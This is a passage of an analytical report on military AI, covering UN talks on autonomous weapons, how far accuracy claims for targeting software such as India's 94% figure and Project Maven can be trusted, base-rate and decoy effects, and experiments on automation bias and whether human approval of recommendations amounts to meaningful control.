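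Russia repeated that it saw no need for new restrictions and wanted the experts' group to remain a forum for discussion. Turkey also opposed a binding instrument, while China asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

Panama's delegate said that if the group received another mandate that did not include negotiations, it should meet for at most five days, because it would only repeat ten years of discussion.

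### The November mandate

The conference ran from 16 November 2026 to the early hours of 21 November. The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that it used the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that most countries supported a binding agreement while the United States and Russia opposed one.

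The two-year period matches Peru's timetable, and leaving the form undecided matches the European position. Opponents of a treaty conceded little, because they can still refuse a binding text after the two years.

A News reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", although Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Nakamitsu said the path to a treaty was still open. The ICRC said states had missed an opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Nakamitsu and the critics can both be right, because the experts have a clearer task than under their previous mandate, which covered only "elements of an instrument", but no government has to accept what they write.

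States that want to move faster have two other routes. Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the CCW, which allows a majority of the members to call a conference on a new protocol. That could start negotiations over the objections of a few states, but CCW members customarily adopt protocols by consensus, so those states could still block the result. Supporters could also write a treaty outside the CCW, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty could ban the targeting of people, a provision the experts left out. It would probably not bind the United States, Russia or Israel, and South Africa and South Korea have warned against splitting the work between forums. The earlier treaties did discourage some states that never joined them, but that effect may be weaker for drone software, which is easier to hide than a minefield.

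### Software that only recommends

Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover much of the software in military headquarters, because the experts' characterisation of these weapons excludes programs that can only recommend a strike.

An Israeli officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person that Lavender had marked. If that is accurate, the software had great influence over who died. But a person approved each target and aircrews dropped ordinary bombs, so no autonomous weapon was involved. A treaty could ban drones that find and attack people on their own and still allow this practice. It might also encourage armies to keep a hurried approval step, because that would put the system outside the treaty.

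Peru's delegate welcomed the September draft's measures against automation bias. But those measures concern autonomous weapons, so they would not apply to an officer who accepts a target from a stand-alone decision-support program.

There are sensible reasons for leaving decision support out. The experts needed years to agree on a description of autonomous weapons, and a text that also covered every map, search tool and ranking program would have been far harder to agree on. Such software can also help a commander avoid striking a hospital, and humanitarian law still applies to every strike. But with decision support left out, states would have to set any specific rules on review time, testing or records for this software elsewhere.

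### Wider efforts on military AI

Several international initiatives cover military AI as a whole, including software that advises commanders, but none is binding. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against and five states abstaining. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The United States has also promoted a political declaration on responsible military AI since 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, though not Russia or China.

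The Netherlands and South Korea, which sponsored the resolution, also began the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM).

| Summit | Document | Who joined |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | About 60 states, including the United States and China |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action | About 60 states, including the United States but not China |
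| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Declaration with 20 principles | 35 of the 85 states attending, without the United States or China |

These texts can go further than the Geneva elements because governments risk less by signing them. A state that endorses a summit declaration accepts no inspection or penalty. By 2026, however, fewer governments were willing to do even that, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

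## Whether predictions are accurate enough in war

The American argument that autonomy can spare civilians holds only if the software is usually right about what it detects. Supporters say it already finds targets better than tired staff do, while critics say its accuracy scores come from tests run in conditions very different from those in war.

In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Katrina Manson, who wrote the book *Project Maven*, offers evidence for both sides. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, she says, the Americans located Russian mobile missile launchers far better than the Ukrainians could. In one case, Ukrainian forces hit a launcher 18 minutes after the Americans reported it. But in an early phase of Maven, Microsoft found it so hard to tell objects apart in drone video that it settled for two labels, "people" and "vehicles". Even if a model applied those labels correctly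 every time, it would not help an officer tell a fighter from a child, or a launcher from a lorry.

### What the Indian Army's 94% describes

The best-known accuracy figure from a recent war is the Indian Army's 94%, which Lieutenant General Sahni gave in his October 2025 briefing on Operation Sindoor. Journalists disagreed about what it measured. The Tribune's *With AI help, hit Pak assets with 94% accuracy in Op Sindoor* presents it as a hit rate, while The Defense Post's *AI Gives India 94% Precision Edge in Operation Sindoor* applies it to "identifying and targeting" Pakistani equipment.

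Sahni's own claims are narrower. In the Tribune article, he says the model and live data let the Army pinpoint where a gun or missile unit "would be located on the border". Rediff quotes him claiming "over 90 per cent accuracy" just after he describes tracking Pakistani sensors, their frequencies and the units they belong to.

| Reading of the figure | What counts as a success | Support |
|---|---|---|
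| Identifying emitters | The software matches a signal to the right radar and unit | Sahni's words in Rediff |
| Locating equipment | A gun or missile unit is where the software put it | Sahni's words in The Tribune and ThePrint |
| Hitting targets | A weapon strikes what its crew aimed at | Headlines, but no quotation |

The first two readings are compatible, because the software locates a missile regiment partly by recognising its radar. Hitting a target is separate from locating it, since a shell can miss a gun that the software located correctly or hit an empty field that the software picked by mistake. The 94% is best read as a claim about location.

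Even on that reading, the accounts leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge it:

- *The denominator.* If the Army checked 50 predicted locations and found the equipment at 47, the score would be 94%, but the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 84% and 98%. A regiment that kept its radios silent may not have entered the count at all.
- *The margin.* A prediction that is 2 kilometres out may be good enough for sending a drone to look, but not for firing artillery.
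- *The false positives.* The accounts do not say how often the software reported equipment where there was none.
- *An independent check.* The Army built the tool, used it and announced the score.

The figure also lacks a simple baseline for comparison, such as the forecast of no change used to judge VIEWS. If 90 of 100 Pakistani units had stayed in their usual positions, predicting positions from last month's map would have been 90% accurate. The software would have been useful only for locating the ten that moved, and nobody has published its accuracy for units that moved.

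### Why most flags can be wrong

Even software that is truly 94% accurate can mislead a commander when targets are rare, for the same reason that most warnings of rare attacks are false alarms. In an invented example, an army watches 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are rocket launchers, and its software correctly identifies 94% of the launchers and 94% of the other vehicles.

| | Launchers | Other vehicles | Total |
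|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 94 | 594 | 688 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 9,306 | 9,312 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 94 of the 688 flags, or about 14%, are correct. The software rarely misidentifies a vehicle, but there are 99 times as many other vehicles as ones it is looking for, so even a low error rate produces mostly false flags.

Suppose that software flags 94% of launchers and 6% of other vehicles, and that 1 in 100 vehicles on a busy road is a launcher. A launcher is about 15.7 times as likely to be flagged as another vehicle, so a flag raises the odds that a vehicle is a launcher from 1:99 to 15.7:99, and about 14% of flags are right. In a depot where half the vehicles are launchers, 94% of the same software's flags would be right. A commander can therefore learn very little about how often flags will be right on a busy road from a developer's test on equal numbers of launchers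 and lorries.

The 10% error rate that Israeli officers reported for Lavender is the more useful kind of figure because it is the percentage of the system's flags that were wrong.

### When a second sensor helps

Suppose that a radar satellite now checks the 688 flagged vehicles. It is also right 94% of the time, both for launchers and for other vehicles, and its errors are independent of the camera's. It flags 88 of the 94 launchers and 36 of the 594 other vehicles, so 71% of the vehicles that both sensors flag are launchers. But the army now misses 12 launchers instead of 6.

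The improvement depends on the two sensors' errors being unrelated. An inflatable launcher with a metallic coating can fool both a camera and a radar. If 200 of the 594 false flags are such decoys, the radar also flags all 200, along with about 24 of the remaining 394 vehicles. Launchers then make up only 28% of what both sensors flag. Adding a third sensor that the same decoys can fool would raise the share to just 29%. A radio receiver might help more, because an inflatable decoy transmits nothing, though the enemy could place a transmitter next to it.

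The number of sources feeding a system is a poor guide to how well its information is cross-checked. If ten of Maven's data feeds repeat one drone's detection, they provide only one independent check.

### New ground, snow and a different angle

Older American figures also cast doubt on the invented example's assumption that the 94% holds wherever the army goes. A week after Maven's first combat trials began in December 2017, its algorithm was identifying people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. A later Bloomberg report, which Nordot relays, put Maven at about 60% for recognising tanks and 30% in snow, compared with 84% for soldiers. The drop in snow shows how much weather can affect accuracy. The two sets of figures cover different tasks, so they don't show that Maven got worse, and the current system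 may do much better.

An experimental US Air Force program failed in a similar way in 2021. It did well until its testers switched to data from a sensor that viewed missiles from a different angle, a change that *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* calls a "subtle tweak". Air Force Times reports that the program was then right about 25% of the time, though its confidence rating was 90%. A commander who set the threshold at 0.9 to be cautious would have had little protection against these errors.

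A recent experiment helps explain such failures. For more than 25 years researchers have tested radar recognition on MSTAR, a public set of images of ten types of military vehicle, and good models now score about 99%. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the middle of each image, including the vehicle, and trained a network on the strip of ground that remained. Using only that ground, the network still identified 73% of the vehicles correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

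Shaya then used a newer image set, which shows 40 models of civilian car, bus and lorry in five kinds of place. In one experiment he trained networks on images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested them on images from factories, city streets and woodland. The table gives the share of vehicles the networks named correctly, compared with 2.5% expected from guessing.

| What the network saw | Familiar scenes | New scenes |
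|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

On new terrain, the network did better when the ground was removed from the images, because what it had learned about the old background led to errors. A larger model already trained on about 180,000 radar images did not solve the problem, scoring 16.8% on whole images of the new scenes.

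Accuracy also fell as the angle of view moved further from those in the training data. With the amount of training data held constant, networks scored 83–89% at the angles they had trained on. They averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

These scores do not predict how often an army's software would fail, because telling apart 40 civilian models is harder than telling a launcher from a bus, and an army would train on more than two kinds of scenery. But a buyer who saw only the 96.8% score would have had no warning of the 22.8% score and no reason to ask for it.

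Military vehicles in the field are hard to detect and recognise because they are often small in the picture and partly hidden. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), who work for defence companies and institutes in six European countries, tested eight families of freely available models on new footage from a French military site and a Norwegian test facility. They used 3,316 frames from 80 videos, which included snow, rain, trees, Soviet-designed tanks and ordinary cars. None of the models could have trained on the footage because it had not been published.

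The models only had to draw a box around each object and label it a person or a vehicle. The researchers scored them by *average precision*, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model misses objects or flags ones that are not there. The best model scored 29. On a stricter version of the measure, no model reached 10 for small objects seen from the air.

A score of 29 does not mean that the model found 29% of the vehicles. Some predicted boxes lost marks because they left out a tank's gun barrel, which hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether a tank is there. More importantly, none of the models had trained on military footage. When the researchers trained them further on drone footage of Chinese cities, the best model's score rose from 19 to 26 on aerial footage but fell from 30 to 22 on ground footage. All the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from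 Norway, so the study can't separate the effect of viewpoint from that of location.

Liezenga and colleagues conclude that developers still need real military data. Armies have some of this data, and their own models should do better, but few armies publish scores that outsiders can check. High scores on MSTAR are no substitute for such scores. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) reports average accuracy of about 96% across five saved versions of one model, but warns that the results may not carry over to a new dataset.

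### Decoys and out-of-date records

An enemy will try to fool targeting software. When American soldiers and marines first tested the software in the Scarlet Dragon exercises in 2020, the algorithm had to find an inflatable tank in the open, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The inflatable was a sensible stand-in for a real tank, and finding it counted as a success. In a war, the same detection would have been a false positive and might have wasted a missile.

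Decoys also change the base rate. If the enemy in the invented example adds 300 inflatable launchers and the software flags them all, it flags 988 objects in total, of which 94 are real launchers. The share of correct flags drops from 14% to under 10%, although the software still recognises lorries as well as before.

Future decoys may be fake images instead of physical objects. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) discusses how an attacker might slip synthetic satellite images into an opponent's supply of pictures. Generated images of weapons can still have flaws, such as a launcher with the wrong number of axles, but an analyst has to look closely to spot them. Several programs that used the same forged image would produce matching results, so the match would not be evidence that the image was real.

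Outdated records cause errors that are harder to notice. Shaya simulated an incomplete reference library by giving networks up-to-date views of 30 vehicle models and only old-angle views of the other ten. At the widest gap, 45 degrees, the networks correctly named just 9% of images of those ten, compared with 22% when no model had up-to-date views. The networks could not answer "unknown", and in 89.5% of the images they mistook the ten vehicles for one of the 30 well-recorded models. An army whose library lacks the enemy's newest lorry could misidentify it in the same way. As a simple safeguard, Shaya suggests that the system send an image to an analyst whenever the library has no view from a similar angle, which it can check because the angle of each image is known.

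Records of places also go out of date. Former officials told Albergotti (2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*) that people working from old information caused the American strike on a school in Minab. Software that searched the same records would have repeated the error unless someone also had it compare new satellite pictures with old ones.

Both problems affect India's archive of radio signals. Sahni told reporters how the software recognises Pakistani units, so Pakistan now knows this and has good reason to swap radars between regiments or leave some transmitting from empty positions. The 94% figure covers four days in May 2025, before Sahni disclosed the method.

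### The comparison with human error

Supporters can fairly reply that none of this shows that people do better. Analysts get tired, misread pictures and never look at most of the footage. The software should be judged by whether a staff makes fewer mistakes with it than without it.

Another invented example shows how strong this reply can be. An analyst who is right 98% of the time has time to examine 1,000 of the 10,000 vehicles. If those are chosen at random, they include about ten launchers, and the analyst finds nearly all of them but wrongly flags about 20 other vehicles. If the analyst instead examines the 688 vehicles that the software flagged, they find 92 launchers and wrongly flag only 12 other vehicles. Although most of the software's flags are wrong, they help the analyst find about nine times as many launchers with fewer false alarms.

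But the 594 vehicles that the software mistook for launchers probably look the most like them. If the analyst also misjudges 20% of these, 119 remain on the list and fewer than half of its entries are launchers. The benefit of human review depends on how well people judge the hard cases and whether they really examine them.

In the only direct comparison among these figures, soldiers did better than Maven on tanks, 84% to 60%. The comparison is old, covers one type of target, and does not test people and software together, which is how armies work. The published summary omits how rested the soldiers were and how long they had.

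Records from real strikes are even harder to use. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced harm to civilians. However, the United States keeps secret which strikes the algorithms assisted, so outsiders cannot compare them with other strikes, and a rise in deaths after Maven was introduced could have other causes.

Shabibi also describes a case in which the software did what its supporters promise. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the commander called in an attack. Helicopters hit a car carrying three men who, according to the survivor, were farm labourers on their way home. Two died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle,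 but if Barakat's account is right, the attackers were wrong to treat it as a threat.

The human baseline is disputed too. For the battle of Deir Ezzor in Syria, Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 695 deaths, while the United States accepts fewer than 30. Human targeting would look more than 20 times as safe under the official figure as under the Airwars count. A fair comparison would count deaths the same way before and after the software arrived, and would account for the number of strikes with and without it and some measure of how difficult the targets were.

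### A test that could settle it

Armies can measure how accurate these predictions are. To do so, independent testers would choose terrain and a season missing from the software's training data, and fill the area with civilian traffic, a few real launchers and decoys designed by a team paid to fool the system. The developers would have to set the software's threshold in advance, and the testers would define what counts as a correct answer before anyone saw the footage.

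The testers would then assign cases at random to three groups: staff working alone, software alone, and staff using the software. All three would get the same sensors and time limits, and some staff would be at the end of a long shift. The testers would record every launcher missed and every civilian vehicle or decoy approved for attack, with separate results for snow, darkness and new terrain.

The test would have to be large. For 90% of the flags in the base-rate example to be correct, the software could wrongly flag only about one in 950 other vehicles. To be 95% confident of that rate, testers would need to show the software about 2,800 such vehicles and see no false flags, then repeat the test for each relevant kind of terrain and weather. Footage of ordinary traffic is cheap, so the main expense would be the launchers and decoys.

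The Pentagon is moving towards less testing. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* reports that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of release, and that a new board can waive testing requirements that are not in statute. Any test result would also become outdated as the software and the enemy changed, which is one reason CSET recommends regularly recertifying the units that use these tools.

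Supporters would be right about a particular system if staff using it approved fewer civilian vehicles as targets than staff working alone and found at least as many launchers. These results would have to come from terrain new to the software and against an opponent trying to deceive it. If the advantage disappeared in snow or against decoys, the critics would be right about that system, even if it had scored well in the laboratory.

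## Whether approving a recommendation amounts to control

People who check software's recommendations can remove only the errors they notice, yet many governments treat the check itself as the safeguard. Admiral Cooper promised that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and the Indian Army says it kept a human in the loop throughout Operation Sindoor. An Israeli intelligence official, quoted by NZ Herald, said an officer must sign off on every recommendation from the military's "big data processing" systems. According to an article in the legal journal JUSTICE, Israel's principle is that only a military commander makes the final decision to use force.

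All these statements could be true of an officer who approves whatever appears on the screen. Approval amounts to control only if the officer is likely to refuse a recommendation that is wrong.

### What the person must know and be able to do

In March 2026 Lieutenant General Shinghal, who wants human control written into Indian law, set out three conditions for it. According to The New Indian Express, he said commanders need enough awareness of the situation, enough time to decide, and the power to override the system, step in or abort an attack.

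For the vehicle beside the warehouse, awareness would include knowing that the "launcher" label rests on one drone video and that nobody has looked for civilians in the past hour. Adequate time would be enough to get a second camera angle. The power to override lets the commander refuse the strike. The power to abort depends on the weapon, since the commander can call off a drone with a working radio link but not a shell that has been fired.

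Wood and Rebera (2026) explain in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* why a person in the loop may still be unable to intervene. The person may not understand the system, may not see every step that matters, may be too slow, or may trust the machine too much to object.

| Source | What the person must know | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
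| Shinghal | The situation around the target | Take adequate time; override, abort and intervene |
| Israel's stated principle | Not specified | Make the final decision to use force |
| Political declaration promoted by the United States, 2023 | What the system can and can't do | Judge its output in context |
| Geneva experts' draft, May 2025 | Not specified | Rely on state measures to detect, correct or reduce automation bias |
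| Nadibaidze and colleagues | Enough to assess outputs critically | Exercise a high level of judgement |
| Wood and Rebera | How the system works and what it may do | Follow the relevant steps and intervene in time |

Among the official statements in the table, only Shinghal's mentions time, and he does not say how much is adequate.

An officer must also be able to refuse without being punished for it. Shinghal described a commander who ignores the software, loses the target and "may be questioned about it later". If the commander approves and the strike goes wrong, the software offers no "moral buffer". An army that requires a written explanation for each refusal, but only a click for each approval, gives its officers a reason to approve.

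Shinghal said that even a system with 90% accuracy should not act automatically, because errors in the other 10% of cases are too dangerous. Requiring human approval reduces that danger only to the extent that the person catches the errors. If 100 of 1,000 strike recommendations are wrong, an officer who catches 80 of them still approves 20 wrong strikes, and one who catches five approves 95.

### Trusting software too much or too little

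Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an *error of commission*, a person follows wrong advice, such as a false "launcher" label. In an *error of omission*, a person fails to act because the software raised no alert, for instance by never looking at a real launcher that it did not flag.

Better software can make the bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. This is understandable, because an officer who has checked 500 correct labels has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

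Hasty approvals can have causes other than automation bias. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* attributes the reported reviews of under a minute to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to approve many targets and analyst fatigue. Kahn and colleagues add that commanders may order staff to accept recommendations above a certain score. Training individual officers to be sceptical would not fix that problem, because the fault lies in the order.

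The opposite tendency is *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject an algorithm's advice even when they have evidence that it is more reliable than their own judgement. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. They say the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected this. The American investigation supports the narrower claim that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. Fifteen years later a Patriot crew made the opposite mistake, believing a false classification and firing on a British jet.

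### The nine-country study

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested both tendencies on about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants had seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer.

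Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after the algorithm's advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI until they learn enough to recognize its limits.

That is plausible, but these figures count every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they measure how much people relied on the algorithm, not whether they relied on it too much. The study also compared different people at one time, so it can't show that a person who learns more about AI will follow the same curve. The survey took place in 2022, before chatbots became common.

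### The West Point experiment

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 took part for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The experiment had four steps:

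1. Participants learned to tell friendly from hostile aircraft by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail.
2. They did five practice rounds with no time limit and learned after each whether they were right.
3. They did ten real rounds, five easier and five harder, with 7 or 10 seconds to answer and part of the aircraft obscured.
4. After each answer they usually received advice and could change their minds.

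The advice varied in three ways. It came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, the researchers described that source as extensively tested or still in testing, and the advice was right or wrong. These combinations made eight treatments. In a ninth, the control, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

The main analysis used AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves.

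| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials analysed | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" correct AI advice, as a share of trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the most useful because it covers only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI. Its 95% confidence intervals are 4.4–12.1% for the cadets and 15.0–21.3% for the public. The cadets were less than half as likely to follow the algorithm when it was wrong, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

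The cadets were more likely than the public to find AI exciting and useful, but less likely to believe that it is more accurate than people. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source as extensively tested, while that description made little difference to the young public sample's answers.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' better judgement, but they accept that they can't prove it, and there are good reasons to doubt it. The public scored 52% in the practice rounds, about what guessing would produce, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of ability. Knowledge and experience of AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against AI training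 as the explanation. The cadets also differed from the public in nationality and military training, and they took the test three years later.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are much weaker evidence. According to the paper, the analysis covered cases in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but it seems to also include trials in which the AI agreed. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in about 44% of rounds, there should be about 520 trials with advice in total, and the analysis has 516. If it does include trials in which the AI agreed, a cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI confirmed it would count as having rejected correct advice, so the similar figures of 44% and 45% may be poor evidence of distrust.

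The experiment also measured only errors of commission. The advice was right about half the time, which is far less accurate than a tool an army buys should be, and the cadets' mistakes could not kill anyone. The experiment is good evidence that cadets can resist bad advice on a simple task they can check, but the result may not carry over to a long shift with a mostly accurate targeting system.

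### Australian trainees and Israeli personnel

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes an experiment in which the software's label appeared on screen while people were deciding whether to shoot. In 2024 the researchers showed 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy videos of a person approaching Australian troops. The trainees had to shoot if the person produced a gun and hold fire if the person produced a phone or camera. Some videos carried a correct label, some a wrong one and some none.

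Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a significant effect. After the first round, the researchers suspected that the videos were too clear for anyone to need a label, so they blurred them and tested a second group. This group made correct decisions 69% of the time, compared with 78% for the first group, but the labels still made no significant difference. With only 27 people in the second group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

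The trainees ignored useful help too, so this result is less encouraging about automation bias than it looks. In the clear videos, the estimated chance of a correct decision about a figure in military clothing fell from 94% with a rifle to 32% with an unusually shaped camera. The trainees did not decide significantly better when the labels were correct, and they remained highly confident even when they were wrong.

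*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports a larger experiment that used military personnel and a realistic copy of a targeting system. It consisted of two tests with 2,015 Israeli participants. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the study's three researchers, summarises the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians might die. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detail. Shereshevsky says they found no automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

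This experiment is the most relevant of the group because its participants were deciding whether to approve strikes. It weakens the common assumption that soldiers will automatically defer to a machine. But people who approved fewer of the software's strikes may not have caught more of its mistakes, since a wary officer could refuse good and bad recommendations equally often. The effect of the added detail is ambiguous for the same reason. It was an improvement if it led people to approve more of the sound strikes, but not if they also approved more of the unsound ones.

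After Schneier (2026) drew attention to the study in *AI for Military Support*, a reader asked whether participants had behaved differently because they were being observed. That concern is reasonable, and an officer in an experiment also doesn't have a commander waiting for more targets.

Surveying officers about their trust in AI cannot replace observing how they use it. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. Lushenko (2023) had earlier warned that officers can approve AI-enhanced weapons they do not trust.

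### The strike that a commander halted

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Shinghal described a senior commander overruling a software recommendation. Business Standard (2026) reports that this happened "during a recent high-tempo military operation". The software recommended an immediate strike with a high probability score, and the commander had seconds to decide. The commander paused to ask what the system might have missed. Enemy troops were in the area, but a civilian evacuation had just begun and was not yet in the data. The commander halted the strike, and the mission later succeeded.

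The following month Shinghal told a similar story at a conference in New Delhi. The New Indian Express presents it as a scenario, not an event. In the February version, enemy troops were present and the problem was the danger to civilians near them. In the March version, the sensor detects movement and the system treats it as troops because only troops are supposed to be there, so it may have misidentified civilians as troops.

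Shinghal may have simplified a real event in March, or the reporters may have understood him differently. Neither report gives a date, place or unit, or names the country whose army was involved. The story is therefore not evidence that Indian commanders reliably overrule bad advice, and nothing links it to Operation Sindoor.

The example still shows why a high score is not enough. In the February version, the software correctly indicated that troops were present but had no information about the evacuation. *Prediction and Judgment* argues that good data and clear judgement become more valuable as prediction gets easier, and this commander needed both. Pausing would not have helped if nobody at headquarters had known about the evacuation.

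The commander in the story may also have had more time than the screen suggested, because the system gave the commander only seconds and the mission still succeeded after a delay. A display that shows when an opportunity closes should also show how the system calculated that time.

Stories like this one are also a biased sample, because people remember the cases in which the doubter was right. Sharma's *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas* retells the case of Stanislav Petrov, who correctly doubted a missile warning in 1983. A summit speaker would be unlikely to describe a commander who paused while a real launcher fired on friendly troops.

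### Training and showing uncertainty

Nadibaidze and colleagues recommend training and practical guidance so that people assess software output critically. Shinghal wants commanders to become "technocrats" who understand what data a system uses and how. The West Point results are encouraging but do not show which part of a cadet's education helped. If the curve in the nine-country study holds for individuals, a short introductory course could increase blind trust by giving people confidence without much understanding.

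Practising with software that is sometimes wrong seems more promising than lectures. An instructor could remove a hospital from the map or label a bus as a launcher, and afterwards show trainees which errors they missed. The exercises should also include advice that is surprising but correct, or trainees may learn to reject everything.

Wood and Rebera put more weight on character, experience and trained intuition, because no rule book can list every reason not to attack. They are right that a commander needs to notice things nobody planned for. But they also hold that many of these qualities can't be quantified, which makes it hard for an army to know whether its training has produced them, though it can at least measure how often trained officers catch errors.

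Another common proposal is to show uncertainty, so that a display shows "launcher, 70%" instead of "launcher". This helps only if about 70% of the objects given that score are launchers, and scores are often less reliable than that on new terrain. People may also turn the score into a fixed threshold for approval. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) quotes a former British officer with Israeli military contacts, who says Israeli target officers accept about 80% for a typical target, 95% for a minor one and as little as 60% for an important one. If this one man's account and the scores are both accurate, four in ten of the targets approved at 60% would be wrong.

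The cadets' response to the words "extensive testing" shows a similar weakness. They sensibly gave more weight to the source that the researchers described this way, but it was no more accurate than the other in the experiment. Armies would have to make sure that such descriptions are true.

A percentage would not have revealed the evacuation either. A list of gaps in the system's evidence would be more useful, such as "no civilian movement data since 09:00" or "all three reports come from the same drone". Kahn and colleagues cite research supporting designs that prompt people to verify an output independently. According to the same research, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

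### Judging first and judging twice

An army could require officers to record their own judgement before they see the recommendation. For example, an analyst would watch a video, write "lorry, probably civilian", and only then learn that the software has classified the vehicle as a launcher. The disagreement would be visible, and someone would have to resolve it.

Participants in the nine-country and West Point experiments all answered before receiving advice, so the results may understate automation bias in systems that show the label first. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiments and showing half the participants the advice at the start.

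Forming a judgement before seeing the recommendation takes time. Two extra minutes for each of 100 recommendations would take one officer more than three hours, and a ship's crew under missile attack could not do it at all. The judgement is also only partly independent if the software has already chosen which clips the officer sees. More time with the same evidence may not help. *Out of three or four in a room* describes the American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, which killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Staff had misread the intelligence, which included eight hours of drone video.

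A second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 20% of wrong recommendations. If their errors are independent, only 4% of wrong recommendations get past both. If half of each reviewer's misses happen because the same report is missing from both their files, and the rest are independent, about 11% get past both. The second reviewer should therefore work from other sources, without knowing what the first decided, and should look for reasons not to strike rather than merely countersign.

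Wood and Rebera also consider using another machine as the overseer. A machine would not get tired, but they think it would miss considerations that can't be programmed. For a narrow task, such as checking coordinates against a current no-strike list, it may still be better than a second person. Wood and Rebera treat human judgement as a finite resource, which is a good reason to save it for questions a machine can't answer.

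### What a low rejection rate can hide

Armies could also track how often officers reject the software's recommendations. This takes little effort because the software can log every decision, but the rejection rate is easy to misread. In this invented example, two units each reject 2% of the recommendations they receive.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 |
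| Wrong ones rejected | 18 | 4 |
| Right ones rejected | 2 | 16 |
| Rejection rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong ones approved | 2 | 196 |

Unit A has good software and careful officers. Unit B has poor software, and its officers reject 20 recommendations more or less at random. The rejection rate depends on three unknowns:

rejection rate = *w* × *c* + (1 − *w*) × *f*

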